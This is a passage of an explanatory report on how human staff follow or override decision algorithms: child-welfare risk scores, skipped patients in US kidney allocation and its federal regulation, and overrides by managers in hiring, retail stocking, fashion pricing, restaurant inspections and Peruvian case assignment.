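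Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed the ones in between. One worker described a 12 as "a very neutral number for me", and another called middling scores "useless". The screen also showed a chart of the chance of removal at each score, which ranged from under 5 percent for scores below 9 to 35 percent for a 20. A team could have agreed on a level of risk that justified an investigation and used the chart to apply it, but none in the recordings did.

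Workers accepted a score without question when it matched what their team had already decided, and otherwise looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. In one meeting, a worker guessed that a family would score 8, but the score was 15. After hearing that the family had little history, the worker decided to "stick with 8".

Some of the workers' reasons were sound. They correctly noted that the score did not account for the injury or divorce described in the latest report, or for whether the caller was trustworthy. Other reasons were mistaken, as when several workers expected the score to rise because of a parent's criminal record, which the tool did not use. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not understand what the scores meant.

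A team that questions only unwelcome scores will catch a bad score that conflicts with a sound first impression. But a score that repeats the team's own mistake will only make the team more confident.

Eiermann and colleagues found two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a team was about to close a physical abuse report that lacked important details. A score of 16 led one worker to point out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already handling an earlier report about the same child. In both cases the score prompted workers to re-examine the evidence, as the attention explanation would predict. Overall, though, the researchers found no association between scores and decisions.

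The two Colorado counties used similar scores and similar meetings, but teams saw the score at different points. In Douglas County, they saw it after discussing the report and reaching a first decision. In Grimon and Mills's trial, they saw it after hearing the allegation but before deliberating. Seeing the score before the discussion can influence what people discuss, while seeing it afterward mostly gives them something to accept or explain away, though nobody has tested this difference directly. A separate trial in Douglas County might have shown whether the score protected children there, but according to Grimon and Mills, the trial could not detect such effects because of disruption from COVID.

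### What workers need in order to catch errors

A worker needs other information to compare a score with to notice that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think Allegheny's screeners coped with the faulty scores largely because they could still open the county's records, which contained the correct history. The screeners had also all learned the job before the tool existed, so they had experience reading those records. Screeners who join later may never acquire that skill if they use the scores from the start.

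*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely to investigate than junior ones at the same risk score. The same tool can therefore lead to different outcomes depending on who is on shift, though this finding does not show that the senior workers were right.

It is less clear whether workers need an explanation of each score. Allegheny's tool gave none. If it had listed the facts behind a score, screeners might have noticed the false zeros and reported the fault much sooner. Or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records, and the fault would then have misled them more.

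In Grimon and Mills's trial, workers knew which facts the tool lacked. The county chose to limit the tool's inputs mainly to family history, and it trained staff with examples of what the tool would miss. In one, a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, but the law required workers to investigate. Workers therefore had a clear task that the tool could not do. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also saw facts that their tool ignored, but most used them badly, so extra information is not enough without the skill to interpret it.

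Team discussion may also help, because one member can notice what another has overlooked. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams reduced some disparities more when they had the score, but they could not detect a difference in children's safety. Team size was not random, and no team member worked alone for comparison, so it remains a reasonable guess that discussion helps.

Few agencies are likely to meet all of these conditions. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, found that the effects of adopting such tools varied across many US counties. On the whole, the tools did not reduce later confirmed maltreatment. Among high-risk children it rose, which could mean that more children came to harm or that investigators found more of the existing harm. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large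 county where a technical limit in the case-management software left some screeners without the score. They conclude that a tool's effect depends on the agency and its workers' behavior as well as on the tool's predictive accuracy.

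## Kidney allocation: skipping patients on the ranked list

The organizations that place donated kidneys in the United States have less discretion than child-welfare screeners, who are free to disagree with a risk score. A rule-based algorithm ranks the patients for each kidney, and national policy requires the organization to offer it in that order. Yet in 2024 more than one in five kidneys transplanted from deceased donors went to someone out of turn.

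Defenders of skipping argue that it saves kidneys that would otherwise be discarded. The evidence for this is weak, since discards rose along with skipping, and about half of the kidneys placed out of order did not meet even a broad definition of "hard to place". But no study shows what would have happened to these kidneys if staff had followed the list, so skipping may have saved some of them.

### One kidney, from donor to recipient

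About 90,000 people in the US wait for a kidney each year. For each donor, the algorithm produces a numbered list of eligible patients called the *match run*. A patient's place on the list depends mainly on time spent waiting (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*). Children, people who live nearby and people whose immune systems are primed to reject donor tissue get extra priority.

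Unlike a risk score, the match run mostly reflects a decision about who has the first claim to a kidney. Staff who depart from it are predicting that the doctors of the patients next in line will turn the kidney down, rather than correcting an existing prediction.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national allocation policy. Discussions in its kidney committee, which OPTN (2025) summarized after an August meeting, show how an allocation can unfold:

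1. Surgeons clamp the donor's blood vessels. This starts the clock on *cold ischemia time*, the hours that the chilled kidney spends without a blood supply.
2. An organ procurement organization (OPO), one of 56 in the country, sends electronic notices to the transplant centers of patients high on the list, often a hundred or more at a time.
3. Each center declines on its patient's behalf or gives a "provisional yes".
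4. OPO staff phone the center of the highest-ranked patient still in the running. Some busy centers don't look closely at a donor until they get this call, so a refusal can come hours after the notice. Staff then move to the next patient.
5. As the kidney gets colder, staff may abandon the order. They phone a center that often accepts difficult kidneys, perhaps from an informal "hot list", and make an *open offer*, which lets the center choose any of its patients. Some OPOs start doing this after only four hours.
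6. Once a center accepts, OPO staff enter a code for each patient they skipped. They have 30 days to do so.

Committee members said the chance of placing a kidney drops steeply after six hours of cooling. The whole process usually takes much longer. In one group that Yu and colleagues studied, even kidneys placed in list order had a median cold time of 19 hours.

In an open offer, the OPO decides which patients to pass over, and the center then decides who receives the kidney.

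### From rare exception to one kidney in five

Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025) reports that out-of-sequence kidney transplants rose from 342 in 2020, or 2 percent of deceased-donor kidney transplants, to 2,927 in 2023, or 16 percent. Yu and colleagues count 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6 percent. Across all organs, the 2024 figure was 19 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

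The kidney figures for 2023 and 2024 come from different counts. Yu and colleagues include departures that staff recorded only in free text, which brings their 2023 total to 3,489. By their count, skipping grew by about a third in 2024, a smaller increase than the other figures suggest.

One common explanation for the rise is a March 2021 policy that replaced local boundaries with circles of 250 nautical miles, to make access less dependent on where patients live. *Increasing Discards as an Unintended Consequence of Recent Changes* (Mohan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how this greatly complicated dealings between OPOs and transplant centers. By June 2025 an average of nearly 20 hours passed between the first and last electronic offer of a kidney. But the policy cannot be the only cause, because *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* dates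 the start of the rise to 2019.

OPOs also face pressure from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which has sorted them into three performance tiers under a December 2020 rule. CMS (2026) credits its reforms with increasing donors by 31 percent and transplants by 25 percent over four years. The ratings depend partly on how many organs are transplanted, so an OPO's results suffer when a kidney goes unused but not when a patient is skipped. Bail judges face a similar imbalance in blame.

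### Does skipping save kidneys?

As skipping spread, the share of recovered kidneys that went unused rose from under 20 percent in 2019 to about 28 percent in 2025. One might expect that share to fall if skipping rescued many kidneys. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities*, which covers 2020 to 2023, found that skipping had "no appreciable impact on utilization rates".

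These trends don't settle whether skipping helps, because OPOs have also been recovering organs from older and sicker donors, and discards might have risen further without skipping. Comparing OPOs with one another has the same weakness. A study cited in the OPTN's remediation plan for the government found that the OPOs that skipped most also handled more low-quality kidneys, so they could have high discard rates even if skipping helped.

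A government representative told the kidney committee that one OPO, which had often skipped patients, discarded fewer kidneys after it returned to list order in early 2025. The rescue argument implies that discards should have risen. But this is only one organization, and its donors or other practices may have changed at the same time.

The quality of the kidneys provides stronger evidence. Doctors grade kidneys from 0 to 100 on the kidney donor profile index, and a higher score means the kidney is expected to last for less time. Some kidneys are hard to place. According to OPTN's *Accelerated Placement of Hard-to-Place Kidneys* (2024), 71.9 percent of recovered kidneys with an index of 86 or more went unused in 2023. But 41 percent of the kidneys that OPOs placed out of order between 2020 and 2023 had an index below 50.

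The kidney committee's draft definition of "hard to place" covers a kidney if the donor has at least two clinical warning signs, such as more than five years of high blood pressure, or if the kidney has been cooling for six hours without being accepted. Only 48 percent of out-of-sequence transplants met that definition. Some of the other kidneys may have been hard to place for reasons missing from the data, such as surgical damage. Others might have reached six hours if patients had not been skipped early. Still, it is unlikely that all of them were at risk of going unused.

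### Two kidneys from the same donor

To make a fairer comparison, Yu and colleagues studied 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in order and the other out of order. The two kidneys share the donor's age, illnesses and cause of death, so donor quality alone cannot explain why only one was placed out of order.

| Median or share | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of order |
| --- | --- | --- |
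| Recipient's position on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Cold time | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |
| Distance traveled (nautical miles) | 122 | 164 |
| Recipient's time on dialysis, if any | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Recipient had not yet started dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Recipient had private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipient was Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Recipient was female | 43.1% | 33.9% |

In these pairs, OPOs began skipping at a median list position of 393 in 2020 and 28 in 2024. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that OPOs have grown more comfortable with skipping. The change is much smaller when measured by centers instead of patients, with a median of 14 centers having received an offer before skipping began in 2020 and 10 in 2024. Staff who have heard from ten centers have more reason for pessimism than a list position of 28 suggests.

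Yu and colleagues also argue that an OPO worried about waste would offer the remaining kidney to the center that had just accepted the donor's other one. Only about one in seven of these kidneys went to that center. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because a center does not want to take the same risk twice.

The longer cold time is weak evidence against skipping patients. The remaining kidney would probably have had a longer cold time even if staff had followed the list, because they would still have been looking for someone to accept it after placing the first kidney.

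The two kidneys from a donor are also not always equal, and the registry does not record damage to a single kidney. In the study's data, 58 percent of the kidneys placed out of order were right kidneys. That figure should be close to 50 percent if only the donor mattered, so centers may have had a reason to prefer the other kidney in some pairs.

The design also leaves out the cases where skipping was most likely to rescue a kidney. Pairs split in this way supplied 38 percent of all out-of-sequence transplants. Nearly half came from donors whose kidneys were both placed out of sequence, and in 2024 those kidneys were of lower quality, with a median index of 64 compared with 55 for the split pairs. The study therefore casts doubt on skipping when the standard process had already placed one of a donor's kidneys, but it provides much less evidence about skipping when that process had placed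 neither.

### The missing comparison

To know whether skipping patients saved a kidney, researchers would have to know what would have happened if staff had kept offering it to patients in order. This is the selective labels problem again, because researchers can observe only the outcome of the choice staff made.

Suppose an organ procurement organization (OPO) places 100 kidneys out of order and surgeons transplant them all. If 40 would otherwise have gone unused, skipping patients produced 40 extra transplants and changed who received the other 60 kidneys. If only five would have gone unused, it produced five extra transplants and changed who received the other 95. The transplant records would look the same in both cases.

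Studies of transplanted kidneys also exclude any kidney that an OPO failed to place after skipping patients, so they cannot measure how often an attempt to rescue a kidney this way succeeds.

After adjusting for differences between recipients, Yu and colleagues estimate that the risk of death was 16 percent lower with a kidney placed out of order, but the data are consistent with anything from 30 percent lower to 2 percent higher. The result for kidney failure was similar. Letting centers choose the recipient therefore brought no clear medical gain. The rescue argument doesn't depend on such a gain, though, because a kidney that works as well as the other one from the same donor still greatly benefits its recipient, and it adds to the supply if it would otherwise have been discarded.

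### Who gains and who loses a turn

The recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys were more often white, male, college-educated and privately insured. Skipping produces some of these differences almost automatically. The list ranks people largely by waiting time, so those further down have usually waited less and are less likely to have started dialysis. If everyone near the top had refused the kidney, it would have gone to similar people without any skipping. The differences show who benefits from skipping, but they do not prove that anyone chose recipients for their insurance or race.

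A few centers perform a third of all out-of-sequence transplants, so a patient's chances depend partly on being registered at a center that OPOs like to call. Other patients are skipped without knowing it. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, points out that a center may never learn that a kidney was available for one of its patients, and that this undermines trust in the whole system. But the number of patients skipped overstates the number who lost a transplant, because many of them would have refused the kidney.

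One doctor on the kidney committee who defends skipping said that 70 to 80 percent of the kidney transplants at his program came from open offers. He sometimes accepts a kidney that his center's coordinators had turned down, because a coordinator reading an electronic notice does not assess it as a surgeon would. He thinks there must be a point at which using the kidney matters more than following the order of the list.

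*Fixing a Mismatch* makes a similar case for older kidneys, which many surgeons would rather transplant quickly nearby than leave waiting for hours while distant centers refuse them. It proposes changing the list to give older patients nearby priority for these kidneys, so that nobody would have to skip patients to place them quickly.

Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon and one of Yu's co-authors, says there is "very little debate" that some kind of rescue route is needed. The two sides disagree mainly about who should be able to start a rescue, and on what evidence.

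### Departures that the records hide

That evidence is often missing. OPO staff are supposed to mark a skipped patient with a specific code, such as "expedited placement attempt", but some instead choose "other, specify" and type an explanation. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* found 122 transplants miscoded in this way in 2021 and 430 in 2023, when they made up 12 percent of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants. Five OPOs accounted for two-thirds of the 2023 cases. The miscoded kidneys were of slightly better quality than the properly coded ones (a median index of 51 against 55), which makes the rescue explanation a little less plausible for them. The codes don't show whether staff were hiding departures from the list or being careless.

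Staff may also enter the "other" code for innocent reasons, such as when they rerun a list and need to mark patients whose centers have already refused. But some open offers leave behind only ordinary refusal codes, so researchers cannot detect them. The published totals are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Timing is an even bigger problem for anyone checking a particular decision. The OPTN's computer system logs electronic offers as staff send them, but it doesn't log phone calls, and staff can enter the codes for skipped patients weeks later. An auditor therefore often can't tell how long the kidney had been on ice when staff began skipping patients, though a long time on ice would be the best justification for doing so.

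### The government restores the order

In September 2023 the OPTN's board told its kidney committee to reduce both discards and out-of-sequence allocation, and to consider faster ways to place some kidneys. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024) describes these as goals for a planned new ranking system. Concern about the rise in skipping then halted work on that system, according to *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* (Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues, 2025).

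The federal government took a harder line. On February 21, 2025, the Secretary of Health and Human Services directed the OPTN to do four things:

- tighten its policies, including a definition of an "offer" and a ban on batched offers
- write a plan for making its members comply
- open any approved expedited-placement protocols to public view
- propose a public tool showing how often patients lose access to organs for which they had matched

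The department also rejected the legal argument that OPOs had used, which relied on a clause in federal regulations about avoiding waste. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* quotes the department's view that the clause gives authority to transplant centers, not OPOs. For example, if a kidney arrives and the intended patient turns out to be too ill for surgery, the center may give it to someone else so it isn't wasted. An OPO may not use the clause to skip patients whose centers it expects to refuse the kidney.

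In August 2025 the department launched a public dashboard, which showed that 15.2 percent of organ allocations in June had been out of sequence. OPOs also received a blunt reminder to follow the match run. The Alliance's *News Center* summarized the reminder for members and added that no exceptions for expedited placement had been approved at the time.

### Turning a habit into a written exception

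The OPTN already had a legal route for exceptions. Since March 2024, its Policy 5.4.G has allowed OPOs to test approved protocols for placing at-risk organs quickly. Each protocol must state which organs and patients qualify, when staff may use it, and what OPOs and hospitals must do, according to a summary of the OPTN's September board meeting (OPTN, 2025). Protocols are public and last no longer than six months unless the OPTN amends them. The board extended the policy through December 31, 2026, partly to try out a new pathway for kidneys.

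That pathway would replace informal judgments with fixed conditions. The table combines the kidney committee's draft with the version that OPTN (2026) described after its January board meeting.

| | Informal skipping | Proposed pathway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it starts | When OPO staff choose | Two clinical warning signs, or six hours of cooling |
| Who gets the offer | Centers that staff decide to call | Patients whose centers have opted them in |
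| How centers respond | One phone call at a time | Several review the offer at once, with a time limit |
| Who receives the kidney | Any patient the center picks | The highest-ranked patient whose center accepts |
| Record | Codes entered up to 30 days later | Time-stamped electronic offers |

The important change is that centers would make most of their refusals in advance. A center that never accepts a certain kind of kidney would set a filter, and the software would automatically skip its patients for those kidneys, so OPO staff would no longer have to guess which centers would refuse. The committee estimated that filters would remove 59 percent of offers in the pathway, compared with 27 percent under standard filters alone, without disproportionately excluding patients by age, race or sex.

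The threshold for faster placement is hard to set. In 2023, 23 percent of donors had at least two warning signs, and 64 percent of their kidneys went unused. Only 8 percent had three or more, and 79 percent of their kidneys went unused. By these figures, a two-sign rule would cover roughly half of all unused kidneys and a three-sign rule roughly a quarter. The two-sign rule could therefore get more of these kidneys used, but it would also speed up the placement of more kidneys that would have been used anyway.

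The committee chose two signs. With the six-hour trigger included, about a third of all kidneys transplanted in 2024 would have qualified, more than OPOs placed out of order that year. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, objected that the criteria were too broad. The exception's breadth would do less damage because the exception would preserve the ranking among the patients who remain eligible.

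HRSA also warned that the cold time of an offer could not be audited, and that trying to discard fewer kidneys might harm patients' long-term health. Committee members replied that centers cannot accept riskier kidneys while being held to the same survival standards. They disagreed about whether to require electronic offers, because phone calls leave no reliable record but may be faster.

By April 2026 skipping had declined from its 2025 level, which OPTN (2026) attributes to closer oversight. This decline offers a test of the rescue argument. If skipping had been saving many kidneys, discards should have risen most at the OPOs that reduced skipping the most, after adjusting for changes in their donors. A trial under Policy 5.4.G could give a clearer answer by randomly assigning kidneys that reach six hours to the new pathway or the ordinary one.

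The same April summary lists several parts of the out-of-sequence work as still in development or paused, and the OPTN board's June 2026 agenda has no item on that work. The basic rule restated in August 2025 therefore still holds, and OPOs must follow the match run unless an approved protocol applies. The policy that permits such protocols will expire at the end of December 2026 unless the board extends it again.

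Enforcement may get stricter. In a rule proposed in January 2026, CMS raised concerns about out-of-sequence allocation (Hall Render, *Proposed OPO Rule Signals Broad Operational and Compliance Changes*, 2026). It expected to issue the final version late that year (CMS, 2026). A separate proposal would let the Secretary enforce critical OPTN policies directly for the first time (HRSA, *July 2026 update*, 2026).

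## Hiring, stock, prices and inspections: managers who override or replace the software

Companies can often check an override against something they already measure, such as profit or how long a new employee stays, so it is easier than in sentencing to tell whether a manager made a mistake or had a different aim. Hiring managers who often went against a job test made worse hires, and merchants who overrode a stock tool cost their company money, except on new products. Overrides of an online retailer's prices ranged from harmful to clearly profitable. Restaurant inspectors in a US city disregarded predictions that were better than their own, but an environmental agency in Peru finished fewer cases on time when an algorithm assigned them instead of managers.

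### Hiring against a test score

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, which they could not name but compared to data entry or call-center work. Turnover was a constant problem. Half of the workers who had left stayed no more than 99 days, and their first several weeks were paid training.

The firms adopted an online test that asks about technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and how the applicant would handle situations at work. The test's vendor matched past applicants' answers with their later job performance, and its algorithm rates each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

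The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed just over 25 percent longer. The test therefore helped even though managers were free to ignore it.

To find out whether managers' departures from the test helped too, Hoffman and colleagues counted *exceptions*. An exception occurs each time a manager hires someone while passing over an applicant with a better color. The count depends partly on who applied, so they divided it by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made:

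exception rate = exceptions made ÷ most exceptions possible

Suppose a manager has five jobs to fill and 20 applicants, of whom 10 are green, six yellow and four red. The manager hires three greens and two yellows. Seven greens remain, so each yellow hire counts as seven exceptions, for a total of 14. The manager could have made at most 70 exceptions, by hiring all four reds, each ahead of 15 better-rated people, and one yellow ahead of 10 greens. The manager's exception rate is therefore 14 out of 70, or 20 percent. The average in the data was 22 percent.

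Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with employment about 6 percent shorter. The opposite would be expected if managers made exceptions only when they had useful private information. The test also helped less where exceptions were common, lengthening employment by about 26 percent at a location with an average exception rate but by only about 9 percent at one whose rate was a standard deviation higher.

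Hoffman and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. For example, the data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have made an exception. But the result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

Some managers might also have had unusually weak green applicants. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens in this group stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence was clearer when managers had hired reds first. The greens they had passed over stayed 14 percent longer than those reds, and the yellows stayed 12 percent longer. The comparison leaves out applicants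 whom managers never hired, who may have been worse.

Among the roughly one quarter of hires with a record of output per hour, there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. These records therefore don't support the explanation that managers knowingly accepted people who would leave early in exchange for faster work.

These checks make it likely that many exceptions were mistakes or reflected personal preferences. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to learn from bad choices. But managers were not randomly given different amounts of freedom. The pattern also concerns managers who make many exceptions, so a ban could still do harm by stopping a manager who makes a few good ones.

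### Auto parts: overrides that paid off on new products

A US car parts retailer tested overrides with an experiment, which the hiring study lacked. Its software flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores, using forecasts based on local car registrations, weather and sales histories. The company's merchants, who decide what the stores carry, rejected more than half of the proposed removals. For 12 months the retailer honored their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The company could therefore compare similar products with and without the override, which the kidney records did not allow.

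Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. The overrides lowered profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products new to the market, by more than 23 percent according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The losses outweighed the gains because most of the products were mature or declining.

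The researchers' explanation is that the software has no sales history for a new part, but merchants can ask manufacturers about demand. Car dealers handle most repairs during a vehicle's warranty period and buy parts directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers see early demand that the retailer's records do not show. Merchants said in interviews that they often talk to the manufacturers.

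The merchants' private information is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not vary what they knew. Every override kept a part that the software would have removed. If the software removed new parts too readily, a rule that kept all new parts might have done as well as the merchants' judgment.

Either explanation supports treating new and old products differently. George Mason University describes a possible division of labor in which merchants choose which products the company carries and the algorithm decides which stores get them. Merchants could then use what they hear from suppliers without having to judge demand for thousands of parts in hundreds of stores.

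### Fashion prices: predicting which overrides will help

Product age separates good overrides from bad ones only roughly. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested a more precise criterion at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer.

Zalando's algorithm sets a discount of 0 to 70 percent for each product in each country, and updates it weekly. It forecasts demand at 15 discount levels and picks the combination of prices that it predicts will earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. These prices take effect unless a category manager, who handles a narrow range such as men's outdoor sportswear, overrides them with lower ones. Managers set the same discount in every country, because adjusting it for each market would take too long. Their overrides covered about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue.

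Managers may spot a trend before it shows up in sales data, but they may also be overconfident or choose a discount that suits one country and not the others. To see whether overrides helped more than they hurt, the company ran two experiments in which it blocked them for randomly chosen groups of products and kept the algorithm's price.

For each override, the researchers used the company's forecasts to estimate the difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's price. They ranked the overrides by this difference. The first experiment ran for 15 days in 12 countries and covered only the worst-ranked half, to limit the risk to the business. The second ran for 13 days in eight countries and covered about 650,000 products, regardless of how any overrides ranked.

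| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Effect of blocking on revenue | Effect of blocking on profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment: worst-ranked half | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | −51% | −32% |

The figures cover only products for which managers had proposed a discount. Blocking the discounts raised prices and so reduced sales in every row. In the last row, the lost sales cost more than the higher prices brought in, so the managers' better-ranked discounts were profitable.

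The 237 percent figure is less dramatic than it looks because it is a percentage of a small total. With the discounts in place, losses on some of these products offset much of the profit on others. The second experiment's lower-ranked half contained the same kind of override, and blocking overrides there produced a gain small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that highly ranked overrides help is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much the low-ranked ones hurt.

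Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount on seasonal clothes. Managers sometimes cut prices to clear excess stock, and the benefit may come later, when the company has fewer unsold coats in spring.

The ranking came from the company's own forecasts, yet the algorithm had not chosen the better price itself. Huelden and colleagues think this is because of its safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. These limits prevent large errors when a forecast is unreliable, but they also rule out some good prices. A manager can go beyond the limits, and if the forecast also favors the manager's price, that agreement gives some assurance that the bigger change is safe. If they are right, a manager may be able to improve on the algorithm without having more information than it uses, because the manager is allowed to exceed its limits.

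Zalando could use the ranking to block the overrides with the worst forecast results and accept the rest. This would raise the share of accepted overrides that are correct without requiring better judgment from managers. The first experiment in effect tested such a filter, but the category managers did not know about it. A permanent filter might change which discounts they propose.

### Restaurant inspectors who kept to their own lists

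Public agencies can't be judged by profit, but some have a main aim that is fairly easy to measure. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) examines restaurant inspections in a US city where the head inspector wanted staff to find the places that posed the greatest risk to public health. Inspectors were supposed to visit every establishment twice a year but reached only about 40 percent of them, so their choice of which ones to visit mattered a great deal.

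For eight weeks in early 2016, the city combined three rankings of restaurants:

- the inspectors' own list, in the order in which they intended to visit
- a simple algorithm's list, based on each restaurant's average number of past violations
- a more complex algorithm's list, which also used reviews and other data from the website Yelp

Each inspector received a list of the top choices from all three, in random order, and was asked to work down it. The lists were so long that inspectors reached only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on them, which left them plenty of room to choose which ones to visit.

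The city gives one point for a minor violation, two for a critical one and five for one that could directly cause illness. A preliminary draft of the study gives these results for restaurants that only one method had ranked in its top 20:

| Who ranked the restaurant highly | Average violation points found | Share visited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors only | 6.8 | 58% |
| Simple algorithm only | 11.7 | 29% |
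| Complex algorithm only | 11.8 | 27% |

The extra data and complexity made no detectable difference, though the study was too small to rule one out. The restaurants chosen by both algorithms were much worse than those the inspectors chose, yet inspectors were half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices. If they had made the same number of visits but started with the algorithms' choices, they would have found about 40 percent more violation points. That calculation assumes the restaurants they skipped were as bad as the ones they visited, which nobody can check because of the selective labels problem. The researchers found no sign that inspectors had visited only the restaurants at the top of the algorithms' lists.

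Inspectors most often defended their choices by saying that the recommendations ignored distance. This was a legitimate concern, since the city encouraged them to group nearby visits. But an algorithm's list often included an unvisited restaurant closer than the one they went to next. Kim and colleagues also found little evidence that inspectors did better at prioritizing overdue inspections, more serious violations or more popular restaurants. In the published version, the researchers conclude that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve other aims, but did not improve outcomes by doing so.

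Unlike Virginia's judges, these inspectors had other aims that the researchers could measure, and their overrides did not serve those aims noticeably better. They most likely overrode the algorithms because they trusted their own rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said inspectors expected more violations at older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. The restaurants that inspectors favored had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for those the two algorithms favored. The other differences were small. Dislike of algorithms is a less likely reason, because the city had told inspectors only that its data team had added restaurants to their lists.

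It is unclear how badly inspectors predict violations, because the city had asked them for the order in which they planned to visit restaurants, and that order may reflect convenience as well as expected violations. Past violations may also partly reflect how strict earlier inspectors were. If so, an algorithm that relies on past violations would send staff back to the restaurants that had been assigned the strictest inspectors.

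### Peru: an algorithm that broke up good matches

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, went further and replaced its managers' judgment with an algorithm for assigning cases. Its legal analysts prepare cases against companies suspected of breaking environmental rules, and a case lapses if the agency takes too long. Team managers had always decided which analyst got which case, often leaving some analysts with much more work than others. The agency built the algorithm in 2023, when it had a large backlog and dozens of temporary staff.

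Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, describe how the algorithm worked:

1. Within each economic sector, it shuffled the cases at random and divided them evenly among the analysts, giving priority to those close to their legal deadline.
2. For each analyst, it chose the most valuable set of cases that would fit into the time available.
3. It scheduled each stage of each case, using standard times for cases of that complexity.
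4. It repeated the process 100 times, and the agency used the version that was expected to finish the most cases by the end of the year.

The algorithm's inputs included each case's complexity and deadline, but nothing about which analysts were good at which cases.

The researchers randomly assigned 56 analysts to receive the algorithm's lists. For another 39, the agency deleted the lists and asked managers to distribute the same cases as they saw fit. The experiment covered 1,405 cases.

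About 40 percent of the cases were finished by the end of 2023. Algorithmic assignment lowered the completion rate by 5 percentage points, although the researchers had registered a prediction that it would rise. The evidence is moderately strong, with p = 0.07 in a test that reshuffled the analysts' group assignments 1,000 times. Fines and appeals showed no clear difference, so there is no sign that managers got cases done faster at the expense of quality.

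Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the loss to poorer matching of cases to analysts. When managers assigned the work, a case given to an experienced analyst was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than one given to a less experienced analyst. Under the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. The algorithm's lists also hurt complex cases more, lowering their timely completion by more than 9 points, compared with about 1 point for simple cases.

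This explanation fits the data but is not proven. The difference between simple and complex cases is only weakly significant, and in another version of the analysis it is not significant. Experienced analysts did not finish more cases on time overall. Matching can matter only if they are better at complex cases in particular, which the study does not test directly. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no support for the rival idea that sharing work more equally would improve output, since the algorithm did no better in teams where workloads had been less equal.

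The matching that the researchers could observe required only information the agency already had, namely each case's complexity grade and each analyst's years of experience. A better algorithm could have used both, though about a third of the analysts had not yet been hired when the agency ran this one. The experiment therefore shows that managers outperformed an algorithm that ignored differences between analysts, which is easier than outperforming a good one. Managers may also have known things about their staff that no database contained, such as who wrote well or worked reliably under pressure, and they may have taken more care because they had fewer people to assign than usual.

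The results in Peru and the US city differed in large part because the tasks differed. A restaurant's past violations predict its future ones well, so even a simple average outperformed the inspectors. Assigning cases requires judging how well a person suits a case, and OEFA's algorithm had only half the information needed for that.

In the same experiment, analysts saw a suggested completion date for some randomly chosen cases, which they were free to ignore. Those cases were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish on time. The gain appeared mainly in cases that managers had assigned, although the difference between those cases and the rest could be due to chance. Some of the gain may have come from analysts moving dated cases ahead of undated ones, which would not raise total output.

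### Latitude as the price of adoption

Zalando's algorithm sets prices even if managers disagree, but many other tools affect decisions only if staff choose to use them. Kim and colleagues interviewed officials in other inspection departments, all of which left the final choice of restaurants to inspectors. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39 percent of the 36 inspectors never used them, and only four people used them every week.

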